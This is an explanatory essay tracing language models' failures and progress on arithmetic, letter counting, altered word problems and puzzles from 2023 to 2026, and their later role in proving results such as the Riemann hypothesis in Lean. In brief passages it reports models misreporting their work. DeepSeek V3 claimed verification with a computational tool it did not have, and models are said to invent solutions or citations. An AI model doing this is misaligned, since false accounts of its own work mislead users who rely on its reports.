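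Tao had tried GPT-4 on real problems and seen it fail. He was predicting what a better model would do with good tools and a competent user, so GPT-4's unaided mistakes could not refute his prediction. FunSearch, which appeared later that year, was early evidence that such a combination could produce new mathematics.

### Was arithmetic the obstacle?

The best measurements of how much arithmetic mattered come from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *SciBench*. They collected 869 problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one. They also sorted GPT-3.5's errors by the skill that was missing. These are the results on problems without pictures:

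| How the researchers asked | GPT-4 correct | GPT-3.5 correct | Share of GPT-3.5's errors due to calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 33.8% | 9.6% | 29.0% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 28.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Step by step, with solved examples | 30.4% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| With solved examples and Python | 43.2% | 19.9% | 6.2% |

Calculation was a weakness. If a perfect calculator had corrected all the calculation errors in the first row, GPT-3.5 would still have solved only about 36% of the problems, up from 10%. Python removed more than half of the remaining calculation errors, but GPT-4 with Python still got most problems wrong. The breakdown is approximate because GPT-3.5 classified the errors, and human annotators discarded about a fifth of its labels.

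Having a model write a program can prevent arithmetic errors but leave room for others, as one problem from a chemistry textbook shows. The task is to find the ratio of the energy a glowing body at 298 K gives off in blue light to the energy it gives off in red. The answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. When GPT-4 reasoned in words, it wrote down the right formula but miscalculated. When it wrote a Python program instead, it put one of the wavelengths in the wrong place in the formula, so the program's arithmetic was correct but its answer, about 4 × 10³³, was wrong.

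Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and with Code Interpreter, and judged that with either tool it performed like a middling undergraduate. It was strongest on problems that needed a single formula, and in one case it found a more elegant solution than Davis's own. It was weak when a problem combined several kinds of calculation or required it to picture a situation. For example, they asked whether two people could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. GPT-4 said no with both tools, but the answer is yes, because the lake is about 300 miles long.

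Sometimes GPT-4 could not use a tool's correct answer. In one problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the correct distance in metres, but the question asked for astronomical units, and GPT-4 failed to convert the result in eight requests. GPT-4 sometimes noticed that a tool's answer made no physical sense, but it seldom worked out what had gone wrong.

Wolfram Alpha and Python ran whatever calculation GPT-4 sent them, even when it was the wrong one for the problem. FunSearch's scoring program instead tested whether the model's result solved the problem, regardless of how the model had reached it. Most scientific questions in 2023 had no such program, so a knowledgeable person had to do the testing.

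In 2023, GPT-4 was useful to scientists mainly for work that a person or a program could easily check, such as commenting on drafts, criticising study designs, recalling half-remembered mathematics and writing candidate programs. It was not fit to compile a bibliography unchecked, solve college physics problems on its own, write graduate-level proofs or predict new data. Better arithmetic would have helped with the physics problems, but little with the other three. Sceptics were right that GPT-4 needed close supervision, but its multiplication errors were a poor guide to which tasks it could help with.

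## How quickly did newer models overtake these failures, and which lasted?

OpenAI fixed some failures almost as soon as critics recorded them. Borji posted his archive of ChatGPT's mistakes on 6 February 2023 to give researchers a reference point for judging later models. An update on 30 January had already fixed one of his examples. By the time he posted the eighth version, on 3 April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.

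No well-known study has systematically retested later models on Borji's archive or Arkoudas's 21 problems, so the record of progress has to come from separate tests with different questions and conditions.

The forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* comes closest to a retest. It reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems that Marcus had used to expose failures of GPT-3. It also quotes a blogger's account of how such disputes usually go, in which a critic finds a trivial task that a new model can't do and concludes that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critic looks for a slightly less trivial one. GPT-4's success fits that account, but Marcus's problems were public before GPT-4 came out, so its training text may have included them and their answers.

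### Multiplication

GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right in early 2023. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, later tested two of its successors and reported in the University of Waterloo's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. OpenAI released GPT-4o and the preview of o1 only four months apart.

Deng still considered o1's limit a major flaw. He argued that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones, so a model that can't has not learned the principle. He may be right, but a model that used the correct method and made occasional errors would also fail more often as the numbers grew, because multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit multiplications, compared with 16 for two four-digit numbers. A sudden collapse at ten digits would support Deng's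 explanation better than a gradual decline, which would suggest accumulating errors.

Anand's *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test that has covered 67 models. Each model had to compute seven products five times, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models did best, missing only the largest product. The latest models from Google, Anthropic and Meta got four of the seven right. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were right on all 35 attempts. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

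The 2025 and 2026 results for the largest product are not comparable because the 2025 answer key was wrong. The correct answer, 121,932,631,112,635,269, has 18 digits, but the programming language JavaScript stores ordinary numbers accurately only to about 16, so it rounded the key. A model could have given the exact product and been marked wrong. Anand corrected the key for 2026 but did not rerun the older models. The error does not affect the progress on the smaller products.

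Anand does not state whether the models could run code. In 2025, the output of one of them, DeepSeek V3, described checking the result with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist, which suggests that the model had no real tool. Others used mental arithmetic tricks. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766.

Thirty-five correct answers are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that got the largest product right only 55% of the time would still get it right five times in a row in about one test out of 20. Some of the answers may have been in a model's training text, because the seven products never change and several consist of digits in counting order, which people like to type into calculators.

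| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2023 | GPT-4 | 59% of three-digit products right |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Struggled with four-digit numbers |
| From September 2024 | o1 | Struggled beyond nine digits |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning models | Six of Anand's seven products right |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | 35 of 35 attempts right |

Deng found that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, yet in Anand's 2025 test, OpenAI's models that answer without long working got 123,456 × 789,012 right. These tests are not directly comparable, because answering one fixed question correctly is easier than answering random ones reliably. Still, models clearly improved, and by 2025 the best had no trouble with the three-digit products that made GPT-4 look incompetent in 2023.

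### Counting letters

Letter counting has improved less evenly. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82% of single words when it answered immediately, and in nearly all of them when it reasoned first. This is still the clearest comparison of the same model with and without reasoning.

Models differed more on longer texts. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count one letter in short Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model had five attempts at each of 20 paragraphs, and a paragraph counted as solved if any attempt was right. On this lenient measure, o1 solved 100% of the paragraphs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30%, GPT-4o 15% and DeepSeek-R1 5%.

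DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, so extended reasoning alone doesn't explain o1's perfect score. Malek and colleagues suspect that tokens contributed to the other models' errors, because the same models were much better at counting words. GPT-4o correctly counted the occurrences of a single word in every paragraph.

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, users shared conversations in which it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Counting letters looks easy, so GPT-5 may have answered without intermediate steps. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported that the AI summary at the top of Google's search results kept finding p's in "Google". ChatGPT failed when he asked it to count the n's in the days of the week.

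These are individual conversations, so they don't provide an error rate. They involve consumer products, which don't always use a company's strongest model or let it work at length. But ordinary users encounter AI through these products, so the impression that models can't count letters has persisted even though the best models now can.

Small models have a cruder form of the problem. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, three families of open models from 2024. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. The paper describes these models as relatively recent, so a reader could easily mistake its results about small models from 2024 for news about AI in 2026.

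### School problems with altered details

Multiplication and spelling are narrow skills. In October 2024, researchers at Apple asked a broader question, whether models that did well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, were reasoning or matching the questions to familiar patterns. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also made some problems longer by adding conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and made others misleading by adding an irrelevant remark.

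In one misleading problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are the scores, in per cent, for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
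|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and tried to reproduce the steps they had seen in training. Changing the numbers in the problems hardly moved GPT-4o's score, so that test is weak evidence for their conclusion about the best models. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points and Phi-3-mini's by about 65, which is much stronger evidence.

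Two later studies re-examined these results, one for the altered numbers and one for the irrelevant remarks. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models on the problems with altered numbers. A model that finds one version of a problem hard will probably find the others hard too, so 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

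They also noticed that the new problems contained larger numbers than the old ones. They measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers *n* written as digits in a problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Each extra digit in a number adds about 1 to γ. The kiwi problem has a γ of about 3.4 with the numbers 44 and 58, and would have 5.4 with 440 and 580. Once Długosz and colleagues controlled for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. When the models wrote Python programs instead of calculating in words, larger numbers no longer measurably hurt their performance. Some of the apparent reasoning failure was therefore weakness in arithmetic.

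A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly in a test of only 100 problems. Most of the models did score lower on the new versions. But they all faced the same 100 templates, so if the original numbers happened to be easier, all the scores would have fallen together. Długosz and colleagues tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters and none of the newer models, and they did not examine the irrelevant remarks.

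*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retested the effect of adding irrelevant remarks to math problems. Apple had not released its versions of those problems, so the post's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks for 945 problems. In March 2026 they tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on them, and the scores fell by almost as much as in Apple's study.

They then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each remark was truly irrelevant. Only 117 of the 945 passed. In a problem about a later month, for example, the remark that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February passed. A remark that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers" failed because it could well change his score. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

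The post presents this as evidence that Apple's findings no longer describe the best models, but its own results suggest that the change came mostly from the questions. The version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published could also handle the questions once the doubtful remarks were removed, and newer models made mistakes when the remarks were left in. Many of the remarks were probably ambiguous, and a solver who wonders why they were included could reasonably use them.

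That excuse doesn't explain every failure. Few adults would subtract a kiwi from the count because it was small. Apple also published a problem about the total cost of some school supplies at today's prices, which mentions that they were 10% cheaper last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90. The filter may also have removed fair but tricky remarks, because a remark that misleads one model could also mislead the model judging it. The researchers tried a second judge, which kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

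The strongest models now seem to have only minor difficulty with problems that are reworded with nothing added. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded mathematics problems. The smaller models' scores fell by 9–11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable.

### Four ways for a failure to disappear

When a new model gets an old question right, the reason matters for what else the model can do. It may have written out its working, used a tool, become better at tasks of that kind, or learned the answer to that particular question. Changing the question, or the conditions, helps to tell these apart:

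| Why the failure disappeared | What to expect on a changed version |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its working | Right, but wrong more often if it has to answer at once |
| The model uses a tool | Right, unless someone turns the tool off |
| The model has improved generally | Right most of the time, even without working or tools |
| The model trained on the famous question | Wrong much more often than on the original |

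Written working and tools are improvements for a user who has them, because a researcher who needs the product of two numbers doesn't care whether the network or a Python program calculated it. A change of design can also bring general improvement. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe and colleagues added information about each token's letters to its embedding. A small model's accuracy at counting letters, tested on thousands of words, rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but neither version could write a word backwards.

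A correct answer to a famous question can be misleading, because the model may have memorised it in training. Counting the r's in "strawberry" became so well known after the summer of 2024 that the words "three r's" must appear next to it on thousands of web pages. A model can learn this the same way it learns the capital of France. If it has only memorised the answer, it will still reply "three" when asked about the misspelling "strawberrry", which has four r's.

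A model could fail this test without having memorised the answer for "strawberry". It might treat the extra r as a typing error and answer for the word the user probably meant. The misspelling also breaks into different tokens, which could make the question harder. A safer test is to compare the model's accuracy on "strawberry" with its accuracy on many ordinary words that haven't become famous examples.

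Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found what looks like a clear case of such training. Their question says how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. They published the question in May 2024, when most models got it wrong. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and it answered correctly almost every time, even when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob. But its accuracy collapsed on a closely related problem about both Alice and Bob, which they had not yet published.

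Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether training on the question could produce this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the published problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most versions of that problem. It also did well on the version with Bob but still failed on the problem about both children. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's training data contained the question, but it shows that training on a problem can make a model look competent, and that swapping a name is too small a change to reveal this.

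### What still failed in 2025

Malek and colleagues, Nezhurina and colleagues, and Davis all found simple problems that some reasoning models got wrong. The newest models they tested date from the first half of 2025, so their results don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

Malek and colleagues generated simple tasks of increasing length. In one, a model had to count occurrences of several words at once. OpenAI's o1 handled six words almost perfectly in ordinary paragraphs, but its accuracy fell below 40% with three or more words in much longer texts. In another, o1 had to say which of four sets of values made a logical formula true. It was right 98–100% of the time on the shortest formulas and 35–43% on the longest, where guessing would score 25%.

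People would find these tasks easy to understand but tedious, and many would also make mistakes. A short program would do most of them perfectly. The results show that reasoning at length let models handle longer problems before errors piled up, but did not remove the limit. Similarly, o1 could multiply longer numbers than GPT-4o, but not numbers of any length.

The failures in a second set of tests are harder to excuse, because the models did worse when the problems were made easier. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

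The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours unchanged or alters it by 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3. In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off until every chameleon is maroon.

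| Model | Original puzzles solved | Easy versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

On 22 of the 97 easy versions, o1 gave a wrong answer that reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. It got the chameleon puzzle right, but it used the argument about multiples of 3 and didn't mention that the two equal groups could pair off.

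Memory of the originals explains part of the drop. Malek and colleagues retold the easy versions of 64 puzzles as different stories, for example with football fans in place of chameleons. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, close to its 58% on the originals. o1's score rose only from 50% to 59%, compared with 77% on the originals, so something besides the familiar wording was also lowering it. The newest model, o3, scored 75% on the easy versions of these 64 puzzles and 73% on the originals.

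This failure matters more to a scientist than a miscounted letter, because research problems often resemble a textbook case but differ in one condition. A model that overlooks the difference will produce a fluent solution to the textbook case instead.

Nezhurina and colleagues found a related weakness in the question about Alice's brother. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 100% depending only on which small numbers the question used. Arithmetic was not the cause, because the models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which also requires adding Alice to her sisters. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer, the kind of voting that solved the million-move puzzle, would not have helped, because the most common answer was wrong where the models did badly.

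Reasoning models did better but were still inconsistent. The researchers tested them on a variant about male and female friends, to avoid questions the models might have seen. DeepSeek-R1 got it right 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%, but their accuracy again varied widely with the numbers used in the question. One smaller model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved 73% of the problems from a demanding American mathematics contest but 0.3% of the problems about friends.

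OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on this problem and two harder variants, and their results varied little. Their scores could reflect better reasoning or exposure to similar questions, and it's hard to tell which because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. The study also used only a few closely related problems, a limitation that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge.

Models looked better on new problems that were not designed around a known weakness. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) tested three versions of ChatGPT in June 2025 on high-school and early university mathematics. Davis, who calls himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", wrote most of the problems and tried to make them confusing for a language model but manageable for a good student. He guessed that a capable mathematics student with suitable software would score 80–90%.

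The o3 model scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how much credit is given for partial answers. A smaller model, o4-mini-high, scored 65%, or about 83% with web search turned on. The reason for the improvement is unclear, because almost none of the problems required information from the web. With only 20 problems, some of the difference may be due to chance.

Most of the errors were ones a person might make. One problem asked for every number *x* that gives a result from 32 to 50 when multiplied by *x* rounded up to a whole number. Both o3 and the searching version of o4-mini-high found the positive solutions but omitted the negative ones, such as −6. All three versions failed a problem about a satellite because they did not distinguish being directly above a place at 40 degrees north from crossing the plane of that circle of latitude.

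Two years earlier, Davis and Aaronson had judged that GPT-4 with tools performed like a middling undergraduate, and its mistakes had often been bizarre. Now Davis thought it would be "laborious" to compile a large collection of such problems that the best version got wrong.

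## What did language models go on to do in science?

Olympiad problems were among the few kinds of mathematics question on which expert graders gave GPT-4 a failing mark in 2023. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a reasoning model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. These models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit.

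An olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two, but researchers starting on an open problem don't know whether current methods can solve it. Some of the early successes on open problems therefore came where a program could score the model's attempts, as in FunSearch. In May 2025, Google DeepMind extended that approach with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite whole programs and an automatic test scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of its kind, which dated from 1969.

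### Ten problems from working mathematicians

Most research mathematics has no program to score the answers. First Proof, run by a team of prominent mathematicians, tested how models do without one. The team collected ten problems from mathematicians in a wide range of fields and paid experts to grade the answers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported the results of the second round in June.

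The team accepted only publicly available models, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the rules. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. The best entrant, IMProofBench, solved six or seven. Scientists at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University had built it around the same ChatGPT model, which could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The scores are ranges because proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws passed, and some answers were borderline.

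The models were good at finding obscure results in the literature and at repeatedly trying standard techniques. On one problem, the model used a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. Models had failed at long chains of steps in 2023, but working through them was now an advantage.

The models also produced a great deal of worthless text. A basic language model given a hard problem may reply that the problem is too difficult, or invent a solution or a citation, so developers have other models check the work and send it back. People still had to judge the results. The graders spent two days at Harvard on a review that normally takes a journal half a year or more. Lauren Williams, a member of the team, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

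First Proof also understated what the strongest models could do, because its second round excluded the companies' internal efforts. In the February pilot round, these had far outperformed the companies' public models.

### Erdős's conjecture and ten more results

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. It concerns *n* points on a flat surface and the number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Cleverer arrangements do better, but Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n* itself. More precisely, for any ε > 0, however small, it should stay below

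n^(1 + ε)

once *n* is large enough. The model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed ε.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and substantially improved on the model's result within weeks. This required them to understand the argument, so their work also checked it.

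On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Three answered further questions by Erdős. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, singled out two others, including the first construction of a non-sofic group. Groups describe symmetries, and a group is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as desired. Nobody had known whether every group was sofic.

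The other result came from Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. Suppose you draw a line between every two points in a set and give each line one of *k* colours. If there are enough points, three of them must form a triangle of a single colour. Six points are enough with two colours, and 17 with three. The model proved that the number needed grows superexponentially with *k*, meaning it eventually exceeds Cᵏ for any fixed number C. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics) in 1998, had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

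He still doubted that models had become better than people at every part of mathematics. If they had, he argued, their much greater speed would have produced "much more of a flood of results". This was a fair inference in August, but on 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results at once.

Gowers also examined the idea that models are best at finding counterexamples. Most of the famous problems they had solved by then, including Erdős's conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra, fitted this idea. He pointed out that the category of counterexamples is hard to define. Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. In purely logical terms, he found a counterexample to the claim that exceptions turn up however far one goes, but no mathematician would describe his theorem that way. Gowers also noted that models could prove difficult statements,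 and he expected his observations to date quickly. The two most important results of the next few months were proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to *x*, and let Li(x) be a standard estimate of that number, obtained by adding up 1/ln *t* continuously from 2 to *x*. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error of this estimate never exceeds

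C × √x × ln x

for some fixed number C. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000, which is small compared with √x, or one million. Computers had confirmed the pattern for enormous ranges of numbers, but only a proof could cover all of them.

Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported on 12 August 2026 that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. The 377 results that OpenAI announced in October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version in which the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* grows no faster than some power of *x* less than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this version. Quanta Magazine's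 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how he and others worked through the proof. It combined known ideas, including techniques that Radziwiłł and his colleague Alexander Dunn had pioneered, although experts had expected a proof to need new concepts.

On 20 November, 100 days after Howlett's article, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with an internal Claude model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself and of a generalisation of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that this took months of repeated attempts guided by his expertise, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

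Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and did not publish a paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that written versions of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages.

### How a machine checks a proof

A proof in Lean consists of very small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. In the false proof about relations that Arkoudas recorded, GPT-4 assumed without justification that two things were equal. In Lean, it would have had to prove the equality, and the kernel would have rejected every attempt because the equality does not hold in general.

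A successful check still leaves some ways to go wrong. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any Lean proof generated by AI. People who use Lean, and those who maintain its shared library Mathlib, spent the next day answering them for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the answers:

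| Question | What could go wrong | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | A faulty definition could make it trivial | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Files could be missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It could prove something that only looks similar | Two independent tools found an exact match |
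| Is the proof valid? | A bug in Lean could let a false step through | Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted every step |

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check on computers at the University of Waterloo, which also covered the generalised version. He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them and found no errors.

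The length of the proof matters for the argument about accumulating errors that Dziri and colleagues made in 2023. Suppose a model wrote 17 million lines and made a mistake in only one line in a million. The chance of no mistakes at all would be

(1 − 0.000001)^17,000,000 ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 24 million. Yet the finished proof has none, because a proof checker finds each bad step and the model can try again. Lean does not give a failed proof the kind of score that FunSearch relied on, but it does show which steps hold, so people and models can divide a long argument into pieces and settle them separately.

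In 2014, Terence Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day write papers in a language that software could check. His fellow panellists were incredulous, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). The obstacle was the work of translating ordinary proofs into formal ones. In May 2026, Meta published what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September, a large group of Claude agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation was sound. By November, Anthropic could formalise the proof in 30 hours.

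The startup Axiom Math then had the classification of finite simple groups formalised, a result whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. It reported finding 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. Arkoudas had worried about readers who cannot spot a mistake in GPT-4's proofs, but in this case software found mistakes that human referees had missed.

Models can also look for errors without Lean. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres records that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the draft.

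A formal proof guarantees only the statement it proves. A model's English proof can differ from its Lean proof, so the English one may be wrong even though the theorem is true. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many other results have had less scrutiny than the Riemann hypothesis. Only about a third of OpenAI's October results came with formal proofs, and in mid-November Buzzard noted that many of those had not yet gone through his last two tests.

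### AI research and biology

Famous results are a selection of successes. OpenAI has published something closer to a success rate, for the work of its own AI researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which are the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

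| Work it would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If attempts were independent and failures easy to spot, a researcher would need an average of 1.3 attempts to succeed at a monitoring task and four to succeed at a coding task of this kind. The heaviest users of these agents run up bills of $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), so failed attempts can be expensive.

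These are a company's estimates of how well its own product works on its own problems. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and probably kept back some they expected to fail, which could have raised the success rates. But as their confidence grew, they could also have handed over harder tasks in October than in March. Either way, more than half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group still needed a person.

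Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to test a model's idea in the laboratory. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had several copies of GPT-4o discuss a project in the roles of different scientists. A person set the direction and gave occasional comments. The agents chose specialised protein-modelling programs, wrote code to combine them and used them to design 92 nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies. Laboratory tests found that two of the 92 bound better to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus, though binding in a laboratory test is only an early step towards a treatment.

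A test of Google's AI co-scientist, a system built from Gemini models, is harder to interpret. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out that certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species by using the tails of different viruses. Before publishing, they asked the system how the DNA spread, and it ranked their explanation first among its suggestions. New Scientist later pointed out that the system had been given an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. The team's experiments had confirmed the explanation but could not show how much of it the system had worked out itself.

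### Answers and understanding

Some mathematicians also worried about correct AI results. On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that AI solutions to important open problems could hold back the fields those problems belong to. His example was the Navier–Stokes question of whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. He wrote that an answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. He considered the problem valuable because attempts to solve it lead to new methods. A solution without usable ideas could spoil the problem as a source of new methods.

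OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the same family of problems, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede quote him in *After Math* (2026) and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" as many people say chess has been.

Making a correct argument readable can take a lot of work. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to construct flows with infinite speeds for related equations, then spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form (Tao, 2026). In November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was fit for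 people to read. One about the Navier–Stokes equations had a clear strategy but needed proper writing up. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranked last because it existed only in Lean.

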